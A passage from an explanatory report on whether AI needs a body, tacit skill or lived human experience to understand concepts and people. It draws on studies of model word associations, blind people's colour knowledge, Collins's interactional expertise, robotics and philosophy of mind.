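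This shows that people can use words and numbers to pass on much of what they know about smells, though it doesn't give a model the experience of smelling a flower.

### What comes to mind unasked

A rating task specifies what the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also tested what models produce without that guidance. The researchers gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. A person given "art" might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, including the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and word associations, then checked whether the models used each category for the same words as people did.

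| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 words | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, 235 words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 words on given dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

When listing freely, the models produced far more word associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and strong recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.30 and 0.26. When the researchers instead named a dimension and asked for a rating, larger models did better, and the best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling.

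The contrast shows that the models have fairly good information about which concepts involve feelings, bodies or other people, but don't use it unless something calls for it. This rules out the simplest explanation, that they lack the information. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small models and found signals that rose and fell with the human ratings. When they strengthened the signal for internal states, the model listed more internal states.

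Training may explain part of the gap. Models that had only learned to predict text, before companies trained them to be helpful assistants, were moderately closer to people. The later training may have led models to write like a reference book, which different training could change.

The human ceiling is also a demanding comparison, because it measures how well one group of people agrees with another, and averaging over a group cancels out individual quirks. One person's lists would presumably agree with the group's much less well. The test measures resemblance to people, not quality, so a lawyer whose first thought about justice is a legal definition could score low without being a worse lawyer.

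Still, the result suggests one way a well-informed adviser could fail. Suppose an official asks a model to list the drawbacks of moving a village to make way for a reservoir. The model might start with compensation, planning law and construction costs, even if it would rate the villagers' grief as very important when asked about it directly. Nobody has shown that the effect extends from single words to this kind of advice, but if it does, that would fit the finding that models meet stated requirements much better than unstated ones.

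### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth provide a natural experiment, because they learn about colour almost entirely from other people's words. The philosopher John Locke thought colour could not be learned this way. He described a blind man who, after much study, claimed to understand scarlet and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Marina Bedny, Judy Kim and their colleagues have shown that Locke underestimated what language can convey. In 2019 Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

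This exception is surprising because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned about animals by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seem to have inferred the answers from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not whether it is brown or white.

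In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas to share a colour because they are the same kind of fruit, and two stop signs to share one because the colour serves a purpose, but neither group expected this of two cars. Both also applied this reasoning to objects the researchers had invented.

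These adults had never seen colour and lacked some particular facts about it, but they understood how it works. Understanding a concept therefore does not always require the matching sense. This does not show that a mind needs no senses at all, because people born blind can still touch, hear, move and feel hungry. A language model has none of a person's bodily experience, but it has read thousands of times that bananas are yellow, so the facts that blind people tend to miss are the ones it is least likely to miss.

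### Which claim survives

The claim that bodies shape human concepts holds up best. The ratings and lists show how regular this influence is. But people have also written down much of what they learned through their bodies, so a machine can learn concepts from text that it would never have formed by itself.

The body probably takes part in some human thinking, such as using a cane or choosing under pressure, though the people with spinal injuries show that Damasio's version of this claim needs qualifying. The claim describes how people do these things, and a machine may do them differently.

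The claim that intelligence requires a body does not hold in general. Its defenders can still argue that bodies were necessary somewhere in the history of any intelligence, since a language model could not exist without the people who wrote its training texts. That may well be true, but it does not limit what the model can do once trained.

Bakshi's moderate claim has not been settled. Taste and smell are the best candidates for knowledge that language conveys badly, and they matter to cooks, perfumers and some nurses. A nurse who smells that a wound has become infected has information that the notes and photograph lack. A machine would need to detect the odour too, but a chemical sensor could do that without being part of a body.

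## Skill that cannot be written down

A chemical sensor might detect an infected wound, but an experienced nurse also knows which wounds deserve a second look, often without being able to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1950s and 1960s with the remark that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd of a thousand, but few could describe the face well enough for a stranger to do it.

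Polanyi also used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip to the left steers left, and the turn pushes the bicycle upright again. At speed *v* and an angle of lean *θ*, the turn stops the fall only if its radius is no greater than

*v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *g* is the strength of gravity. At 4 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, that is about 19 metres. At half the speed it is less than 5 metres, so a slow cyclist has to steer four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

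Language models learn mainly from what people have written. If part of an expert's skill has never been written down, a model trained on everything in print could still lack it. Whether this would keep AI behind human experts permanently depends on why nobody has written the skill down.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent most of his career studying how scientists learn from each other, gives three reasons why a skill may go unwritten. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls the resulting kinds of knowledge relational, somatic and collective.

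*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could tell but don't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realize anyone needs to hear it. In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser. Collins and Thorne (2026) recount in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that many worked from circuit diagrams and failed. The diagram showed a wire joining an electrode to a capacitor, a device that stores charge. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so they put it on the bench. Laboratories with a working laser hung it upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. In a long wire the current could not build up fast enough. Someone who had spent time with a successful group would copy the frame, perhaps without knowing why it mattered. The explanation appeared in print only later.

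An AI can learn this kind of knowledge once somebody writes it down. But Collins and Thorne point out that new research keeps producing more of it, so the written record is always behind the best laboratories. A machine could also find the answer by experiment, if it tried varying the length of the wire.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. Commoncog, a website about expertise, gives a tennis backhand and guitar playing as examples. Collins thinks that this kind can also be explained in principle, and that only the way human bodies and brains work stops people from following the bicycle formula. A bicycle would topple more slowly on the Moon, so a rider there might have time to use the formula. A fast enough machine can balance by calculation on Earth, and the Japanese company Murata showed a small robot riding a bicycle in 2005.

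*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it through traffic also requires knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins gives the example of a martial artist who could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat. This would not count as a good move, and only the community of martial artists decides what does. Likewise, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but the people who eat bread judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins holds that nobody can make this third kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that a future discovery might change that.

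Most skilled work combines all three. A surgeon has somatic skill in the hands, picks up relational knowledge from colleagues who never thought to publish it, and relies on a collective sense of when an operation is too risky to offer.

### Dreyfus and the rules experts don't follow

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that experts do not work by following rules. He and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed set by the instructor. With practice, the driver begins to notice things the rule left out, such as the sound of the engine. An expert sees what to do and does it without consulting a rule. If a programmer asks experts how they decide, they tend to recall the rules they learned as beginners, and a program built from those rules will perform like a beginner.

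Dreyfus aimed this argument at the AI of the time, which followed rules written by people. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how programmers in the 1980s interviewed specialists and turned their answers into code. These programs failed when it was sensible to break a rule, and their rules went out of date as society changed.

Dreyfus was much less successful with chess. He argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while a computer can only work through possible moves, and the number of possibilities multiplies with each move ahead. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining 1.5 million sequences, and looking ten ahead means nearly 3 million billion. Dreyfus concluded that no computer would beat a grandmaster. But a machine did not have to search to the end of the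 game. Collins notes that, to everyone's surprise, a machine could beat anyone by searching only a little further than earlier programs and estimating the strength of each position it reached. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters think, but the machine won by a different method.

Modern systems learn from examples, so the argument against written rules does not apply to them directly. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as the explicit instructions a computer needs. Perhaps nobody can, but computers turned out not to need those instructions. Training adjusts a neural network's values until its outputs fit the examples, and the network's skill resembles the cyclist's in that its engineers usually can't say what rule, if any, it has learned.

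A network running on a computer still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and they describe driving no better than the chemistry of nerve cells does. Dreyfus's remaining argument, which does not concern rules, is that a machine without a human body and human needs could not tell what matters in a situation. If correct, this would be a reason to expect poor judgement from learned systems.

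By Lowney's account, Collins also expected that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because this takes social knowledge that no algorithm can capture. Driverless taxis now do it in several American cities. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs many of them, reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Collins could reply that the cars have learned only as much of the local customs as driving requires, and that they call on human staff when a situation confuses them. Even so, the cars show that a machine can perform a skill with a large collective part without anyone having made that part explicit.

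### Passing as a physicist

Another of Collins's well-known ideas, interactional expertise, favours the machines. It is fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with practitioners without doing the work oneself. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. The idea grew partly out of Collins's years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events such as colliding stars. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, admits being unable to do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. Yet Collins could discuss the physics over lunch and make reasonable technical judgements.

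Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain how this is possible by distinguishing a community from its members. A community needs people with the right bodies to create the language of a practice, but an individual can then learn that language without such a body. For example, lions would never have invented the word "chair", because their knees do not bend the way ours do, but a talking lion cub raised among people could learn to recognise and discuss chairs as well as anyone. Collins and Evans also make a deliberately bold conjecture that, in any test that uses only language, someone immersed enough in a field's talk could be indistinguishable from someone who does the work.

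To test such claims, Collins and Evans revived the parlour game on which Alan Turing modelled his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong, and the judge has to work out which is which. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, define the pass rate as

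1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses,

where "all guesses" includes answers of "don't know". If the judges do no better than a coin toss, the pass rate is 100 per cent. If they are always right, it is zero.

In the best-known experiment, colour-blind people pretended to see colour normally, and judges with normal colour vision could not tell them from people who really could. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives immersed in the language of people who see colours. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the 2006 report on this work, adds that judges could pick out pretenders who lacked this immersion.

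A later experiment with blind people makes the contrast clearer. Collins and colleagues report that blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13 per cent of the time. If these are pass rates as defined above and every judge made a choice, the judges were right about 57 per cent of the time when blind people posed as sighted and about 93 per cent of the time when sighted people posed as blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk every day, but few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people.

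Collins also took the test posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field set seven questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine others in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. The organisers made the task easier for Collins by excluding mathematical and personal questions and by editing the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

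Collins repeated the exercise in 2015, after some years of less contact with the field. The test had eight new questions, and markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
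| Three astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to themselves and well above other physicists, who had much more training in physics but less contact with this field. The social scientists in the last column gave everyone about the same score. This suggests that people outside a field cannot tell real understanding from confident talk, so a layperson's good opinion of a chatbot's physics is almost no evidence that the chatbot understands physics.

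The tests are small and have some technical weaknesses. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) note in *The Modified Imitation Game* that the judges in the experiment with blind people made up their own questions, so some pretenders faced harder ones than others. Some participants also played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. Arsal and colleagues instead asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once as a member of the other group. New judges then assessed the descriptions one at a time. The researchers too found evidence that people can acquire tacit knowledge through immersion in a group.

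### What this implies for a system that has only read

These experiments are evidence against the view that only people who practise a skill can understand it well enough to discuss it. Many expert jobs consist largely of such discussion. Collins and Evans mention peer reviewers, managers of technical projects and sports coaches who never played the sport. An AI with interactional expertise could do much of this work without a body, and in principle do it better than any person, because one system could be fluent in every field.

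But the successful pretenders had all learned through years of conversation, not by reading. The experiments did not include anyone who had read millions of pages about blindness without meeting a blind person, so they do not show how well such a reader would do. The pretenders also could not do what they talked about. Collins could explain the noise in a detector but could not have reduced it, and learning to discuss surgery like a surgeon does not by itself teach a language model to operate.

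Interactional expertise also goes out of date. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure that the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why a detector might work better underground. He remembered the main problem as changes in the density of the air above, which had been the accepted view a decade earlier. Since then, the physicists had decided that small ripples in the ground mattered much more. A language model can make the same kind of mistake when a field changes after its training ends, although its makers can retrain it or give it access to new papers.

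### A body or an upbringing

Collins disagreed with Dreyfus about the need for a body. He cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been severely disabled from birth and had barely used her hands, yet spoke fluently. For Collins, what machines lack is socialisation, the process by which newcomers pick up a community's ways from its members.

Children learn their language and their first ideas of truth and right conduct at home, from a few people they trust. Collins argues in the 2024 paper that language models skip this stage. They begin with the internet, where sound opinions and crackpot ones look alike, and their makers then try to correct the results. To show that consciousness is not the issue, he imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and is raised only on the internet. The baby would be conscious but have no stable world to start from.

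Scientists go through a second, narrower socialisation. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard way of building detectors. They decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style struck them as cranky. Collins and Thorne argue that this sort of judgement comes mostly from talk within small, closed groups, which language models cannot access. In the 2016 account of the imitation game, Collins describes a physicist who published a paper in 1996 claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked around the field, no one else had read it, because its author had lost all credibility. Nearly twenty years later, Collins and colleagues found that the screening software of the main online archive for physics papers still did not flag it.

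The best reply is that experts dismiss papers without reading them because they have too little time. A system that could read every paper and check every calculation would have less need to know an author's reputation. Reputation would still matter for measurements that nobody can check without repeating the experiment, though the system could compare them with the rest of the literature. It might also notice the rare outsider who was right, whom the physicists admitted they could miss.

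A second reply is that models lack only access to experts' conversations. Much scientific discussion now takes place by email or video call, and a research group could let a model read and listen to all of it. Collins and Thorne accept that this could work, and even suggest placing a model in an expert community to learn as Collins did. But they warn that the model would need exposure in the right order, including a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialist one. They also warn that if models learned from everyone's speech, no community would control what went into them the way scientists now control who joins their discussions.

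Collins's predictions about language models have held up less well than the account of human expertise. According to a review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an earlier book by Collins argued that deep learning, the method behind today's models, could not produce human-level intelligence, especially in language. By 2024 Collins was writing of startling improvements in how machines handle language. Collins and Thorne now say that models appear to get cleverer mainly because people have written down more answers for them to absorb. Their example is a simplified version of a well-known probability puzzle, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later models got right after people had discussed it online. That may explain the later models' success on the puzzle, but it cannot explain the AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, since no one had written down a proof for a model to find.

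Collins could still be right despite the proofs, because a computer can check them. Experts rely much more on shared judgement in open-ended work, where AI is still weaker. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and attributes them mostly to where the models get their information. If that is right, better access to information should reduce the failures. Someone could test this by giving a model a research group's emails and meeting recordings, then checking whether it chooses to ignore the same papers as the group's members.

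### Moravec's paradox and the state of robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has improved animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy because the brain does the hard part without our noticing.

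Systems that learn from data may also struggle with physical skills because they have too little data to learn from. People have left an enormous written record of their reasoning, but no comparable record of the forces their fingers apply. Engineers have to collect that data, usually by having a person guide a robot through a task many times. If this shortage is the main obstacle, the paradox will weaken as robots get more practice. Evolution's head start would then matter only because it makes the shortage larger.

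Some robots already do well at delicate work. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a surgical robot, trained on recordings of people performing the procedure, had done the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal by itself. It succeeded on all eight pig organs in the test but was slower than a surgeon. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or serious bleeding. It also did not have to decide whether to operate.

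Driving is the better evidence of machine skill, since driverless taxis work on public roads among people who behave unpredictably. But driving also suits machines unusually well, because a car has only a few controls and the whole fleet can learn from every trip. A plumber has to move his hands in many more ways and feel whether an old joint is about to crack. Success at driving is therefore weak evidence of how soon a robot could replace a plumber, but it does show that Moravec's paradox has exceptions among skills that many adults take months to learn.

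### At the laboratory bench

Laboratory science combines the kind of reasoning at which AI is strongest with manual skill. In "self-driving" laboratories, an AI plans experiments and machines carry them out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science Agents*, presented at a conference at the end of November, argue that these laboratories lack three things:

- **A feel for materials.** A language model can write instructions that read well but don't work, such as a stirring speed that makes the liquid splash out.
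- **Adjustment during the work.** The planning software cannot see a spill, and the robot that could see it cannot reason about it.
- **Improvement through practice.** A robot's thousandth attempt at a routine measurement is no better than its first.

A chemist, by contrast, learns from handling liquids how a thick one resists the pipette, and adjusts without thinking about it.

Chen and colleagues built a system meant to fill these gaps. It combines a language-model planner with a memory of past experiments, a program that picks promising settings to try next, and a two-armed robot with cameras. They used it to remove dye from waste water by passing a current through the water. The system could vary five settings, including voltage and acidity, in more than 200 million combinations. After 15 rounds and about 45 hours, the share of light that passed through the treated water had risen from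 82 to 99.7 per cent.

The gain is larger than it looks, because the amount of dye is proportional to the negative logarithm of the light that gets through. That value fell from 0.086 at 82 per cent to 0.0013 at 99.7 per cent, so 98.5 per cent less dye remained than after the early runs. Chen and colleagues estimate that two researchers would have needed about 30 days to search such a large space by hand.

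The experiment is less informative about skill. Results stayed between 86 and 88 per cent for eight rounds, reached 89 in the fourteenth and jumped to 99.7 in the last, so the main finding depends on a single run. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of planning, optimisation and careful handling, but they did not compare the system with another optimiser or with a version that lacked the robot. They list such comparisons as future work. The robot had learned its movements by imitating people. In a separate demonstration, it moved a rack and placed an electrode in a beaker with the rack in three different positions. This shows some ability to adapt, but not that the robot's handling improved with practice, which was the third thing Chen and colleagues said was missing.

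People had also chosen which settings the system could vary. In Collins's laser story, nobody had thought of the length of the wire as a setting, so an optimiser that adjusted only the voltage and the gas could have run for years without producing a working laser. To discover relational knowledge by experiment, a machine has to consider causes outside the settings it was given, as a good experimenter does when a reliable procedure suddenly fails.

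Another way to examine laboratory skill is to see whether AI can teach it. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of standard biology laboratory tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Few in either group completed the core series, about 5 per cent with AI and 7 per cent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but again not by enough to rule out chance.

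The beginners could do the physical work at a bench but had little practice, and advice in words did not make up for that, which fits Polanyi's view of skill. But the trial cannot show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the beginners failed to ask for it, since a novice may not notice a detail that an expert would mention. The models were also more than a year older than those of late 2026. An adviser that watched through a camera and corrected people as they worked might help more, because beginners would not need to know what to ask.

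### Whether the barrier is permanent

The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues in *The limits of knowledge in AI* that much knowledge never reaches the internet, and that researchers rarely publish the failures from which they learned most. He plays classical guitar, and says that no video can capture the fine coordination between a guitarist's hands, which even the player can't describe. He thinks a robot could not acquire this knowledge either, because it belongs to a human body, with its nerves and hormones.

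A machine could learn to play the guitar without extracting the guitarist's knowledge, as human students have to. A teacher demonstrates and corrects, and the students develop their own coordination, in hands of a different size. A robot with microphones and force sensors could do the same by playing a passage, comparing the sound with a good performance and trying again. Its skill would differ from the guitarist's, but that does not matter if the playing is as good.

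Robots could also record all of their own failures. Chen and colleagues' system stores failed experiments along with successful ones. A thousand robots practising 20 hours a day would gather 7.3 million hours of experience in a year, equal to about 3,650 years of full-time work by one person, and each could use what the others had learned. Not all of that practice would be useful, because the robots would repeat many of the same mistakes and some tasks give no clear sign of success. But human apprentices have the same difficulties and far fewer hours of practice.

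Herrmann-Pillath also allows that AI might develop other forms of intelligence, but insists that a simulation will always lag behind the real thing. Chess programs are a counterexample, since they began as imitations of a human activity and are now far better at it than people. A commenter on the essay makes the stronger point that when someone follows a language model's advice and it works, the model usually gets no report of the result, so it misses the feedback that builds expertise. Companies could correct this by recording outcomes, though users would lose some privacy.

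Somatic tacit knowledge is therefore unlikely to be a permanent barrier. It may hold robots back for years in trades where practice is expensive or mistakes are dangerous, but the arguments of Polanyi, Dreyfus and Herrmann-Pillath do not rule out a machine with suitable hands and senses acquiring a skill of its own. Some relational knowledge will always be out of reach for both machines and human newcomers, because people keep creating more of it.

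Collective knowledge is harder for a machine to gather by itself, because other people set the standards, which keep changing. A robot can find out alone whether a pipe joint leaks, but not whether a joke at a bedside is kind or cruel. To learn that, it would have to spend time among the people concerned, and they would have to behave in front of it as they do among themselves. A hospital could let a system listen to every conversation between nurses on a ward, but nurses who knew it was listening might stop saying what they think of a patient's chances.

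## Whether one must have lived a human life to understand people

Suppose the nurses forgot that the system was there and talked freely for years. Many people would still deny that it understood them, because it has never been exhausted at four in the morning or afraid of having given the wrong dose. Lived experience is what a person knows from having been in a situation, as opposed to having been told of it. The argument that AI cannot understand people without it has three premises:

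1. To understand why people act, one must grasp their motives from the inside.
2. To grasp a motive from the inside, one must have had a motive of that kind.
3. An AI has never had such motives.

If all three are true, an AI cannot understand why people act. *Contingent Intelligence* (2025) makes a broad version of this argument. It holds that human intelligence depends on having a body, knowing that one will die and having something at stake. It also holds that feeling pain moves us in a way that information about an injury does not.

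### Feeling, predicting and explaining

"Understanding people" can mean knowing what their experiences are like (which philosophers call phenomenal knowledge), predicting what they will do, or explaining why they did something.

A widow knows what it is like to lose a husband. An actuary who has never lost anyone may know that people are more likely to die in the months after their spouse does, and can predict roughly how many will. But neither kind of knowledge explains the extra deaths. To explain them, someone has to find out what happens to the bereaved in those months. Some may stop eating properly, or have lost the person who reminded them to take their pills.

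The claim that one must have lived a human life to understand people is very plausible if "understand" means knowing what grief is like. It fails if "understand" means predict, since an actuary can make predictions about people without having grieved. Explanation is the difficult case, because it depends on what knowing how an experience feels would add to an explanation.

### What Mary learns

Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) presents one of the two thought experiments that have dominated the discussion of phenomenal knowledge, or knowledge of what an experience is like. Nagel chose bats because they perceive the world mainly by sonar, which resembles none of our senses. You can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth, but you learn only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat. Nagel concluded that some facts about experience are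 accessible only from a particular point of view.

Nagel thought people could still understand one another's experiences, because similar creatures share a type of point of view. He also thought this understanding comes in degrees, and suggested that blind people who detect objects by tapping a cane might be able to imagine very roughly what a bat's sonar is like. He accepted that Martians who could not imagine our experience might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. Zoologists are already in this position with bats, since they can explain how a bat catches a moth in the dark and the bat cannot.

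The other thought experiment is closer to the situation of a language model. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson inferred that physical information leaves out the felt qualities of experience, or *qualia*.

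But Jackson stipulated that, before she left, Mary already knew exactly how light from the sky affects the eye and brain and leads someone to say "The sky is blue". She could therefore fully explain why people say such things without knowing what blue looks like. Jackson accepted this, and argued that qualia may have no effect on the physical world. When a film shows Lee Marvin's fist moving and then John Wayne's head jerking back, the projector produces both images, and the first does not cause the second. In the same way, an event in the brain might cause both the hurtfulness of a burn and the pulling away of the hand.

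Most people find it hard to believe that the way pain feels never affects what anyone does, and *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (Garvey, 2011) records that Jackson himself later became a physicalist. If feelings are physical processes that affect behaviour, a complete account of its causes would include them, under a physical description that Mary could learn in her room. On either view, someone with Mary's science would not need to have had an experience to explain what people do because of it.

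Unlike Mary, historians, doctors and language models all work from incomplete information, and having had an experience might help them fill the gaps. David Lewis's reply to Jackson, *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), suggests how. Lewis argued that Mary gains no information but does gain the abilities to recognise the experience, imagine it, and predict her own behaviour by imagining it. In his example, someone who has tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can easily tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He compared people who haven't tasted it to a machine that can store any description but can recognise a pattern only after being shown it. Given a full description of a new pattern, the machine still "lacks an ability but it doesn't lack information".

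Philosophers still disagree about this reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions behind Jackson's argument, one of which is that Mary gains information rather than an ability. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, starts from a tension between two plausible ideas. One is that you must have had an experience to know what it is like. The other is that knowing what it is like means knowing the answer to a question, and people can usually tell others the answers they know.

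If Lewis is right, the second premise is a practical question, because there is often another way to get the result that an ability provides. A café owner who has never tasted Vegemite can predict how much Vegemite ice cream will sell by counting the bowls that come back empty. Imagination is quicker for predicting your own behaviour but less reliable for predicting other people's, since someone who loves Vegemite will tend to imagine that customers do too.

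### Whether an AI has had any motives

The third premise depends on what counts as a motive. If motives are just goals that guide behaviour, AI agents have them. An agent told to repair a program, for example, will keep changing the code until the tests pass. But if motives have to be felt, as hunger and shame are, the premise depends on whether AI systems have any experience, which nobody knows.

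Some writers are confident that current AI systems have no subjective experience. *Contingent Intelligence* asserts that these systems show no evidence of it. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, is open to the idea that a computer could have experience, and imagines replacing a salamander's brain cells one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job. Yet he denies that there is anything it is like to be the AI systems that companies are now building. Nagel was more cautious about machines that behave like people, writing in a footnote that perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, and that we could not find out by analysing the concept of experience.

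Language models now talk much like people, including about feelings. This is weak evidence that they feel anything, because they learned to talk about feelings from what people wrote and might produce the same sentences either way.

But the argument could hold even if AI has feelings. A system that has never had a stomach has presumably never been hungry, whatever else it may have felt, and its experiences might be as foreign to us as a bat's. The third premise is therefore fairly safe for motives that come from the body or from growing up in a family. The argument depends on whether explaining an action requires seeing it from the inside, and whether only those who have had the motive can do so.

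### Caesar at the Rubicon

Historians and social theorists have argued about the first of these questions since the nineteenth century. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". He meant that the study of people has its own method, which German writers call *Verstehen*. This report uses the term "empathic understanding" for this method, which means grasping an action by seeing why it seemed the right thing to do from the agent's point of view.

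The English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood gave the idea its best-known form. He distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. When Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC, the outside was the movement of troops across a small river, and the inside was Caesar's thinking, including his knowledge that Roman law forbade a general to bring an army into Italy. Collingwood held that a historian explains the crossing by rethinking Caesar's thoughts and seeing how they led to it.

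This supports the first premise but not the second. Collingwood thought that historians could re-enact reasoning, which is the same whoever goes through it, but not mere sensations and feelings, which pass with the moment. Caesar's enemies meant to prosecute him as soon as he gave up his command. Anyone who can follow that reasoning can see why Caesar kept his army, even someone who has never commanded anything.

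Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, rejected the whole approach. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) describes his 1942 argument that explaining any event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. One of his sample laws was that groups migrate to regions with better living conditions. Combined with the facts about two particular regions, this law implies the migration from one to the other.

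In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim argued that motives can be ordinary causes. Their example was a fall in cotton prices in the autumn of 1946, so steep that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago had to suspend trading. Newspapers traced it to a New Orleans speculator who feared that his holdings were too large and began to sell, after which smaller speculators panicked and copied him. His fear and beliefs existed before the sale, so they could be among its causes. They couldn't be observed directly, but neither can electric charges, which physicists detect by indirect tests. Hempel thought empathy was at most a way of thinking up hypotheses. He and Oppenheim warned that familiar motives make us feel that we understand an action, and that it is very easy to invent a motive afterward.

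The main trouble with this account is that social scientists have never found the laws it requires, as *Hempel after 70 years* points out. "People act out of self-interest", for instance, is true only of some people some of the time. The essay recommends looking instead for mechanisms, meaning recurring processes that combine differently in different places. The social scientists McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly, for example, found competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, although the two ended very differently. Tracing a mechanism requires knowing what motivated the people involved, but investigators can often learn this from letters, interviews and meeting minutes, and so could a machine.

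The philosopher Karsten Stueber has a better argument for the first premise, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Suppose a man turns down a well-paid job in another city. He knows the salary, the rent, the capital of Peru and the condition of his mother's knees. Only some of these could be his reasons, and nobody has written general rules for identifying the relevant ones. Stueber concludes that we identify them by re-enacting the man's thoughts in our own minds and noticing which ones matter.

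Stueber's argument was strong when no machine could judge relevance in ordinary life. Now a language model given this list will pick out the mother's knees, although no one has written the rules for it either. Either re-enactment is not the only method, or something in the model does what re-enactment does, even though the model has not lived a human life. The model may still judge relevance differently from us. In the experiment on abstract words, models with no restrictions on what to list mentioned far fewer emotions and inner states than people did.

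The German sociologist Max Weber took a position between Dilthey's and Hempel's. In *Definition of Sociology*, he quoted the remark that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". He thought that imagining oneself in another person's place was a great help but not essential. We can work out how an emotion affected someone's choices even if we cannot feel it as strongly. If someone's values are too remote for sympathy, we can take them as given and see what followed from them. A historian with no religious feeling can explain that a hermit gave away his farm because he believed owning it endangered his soul.

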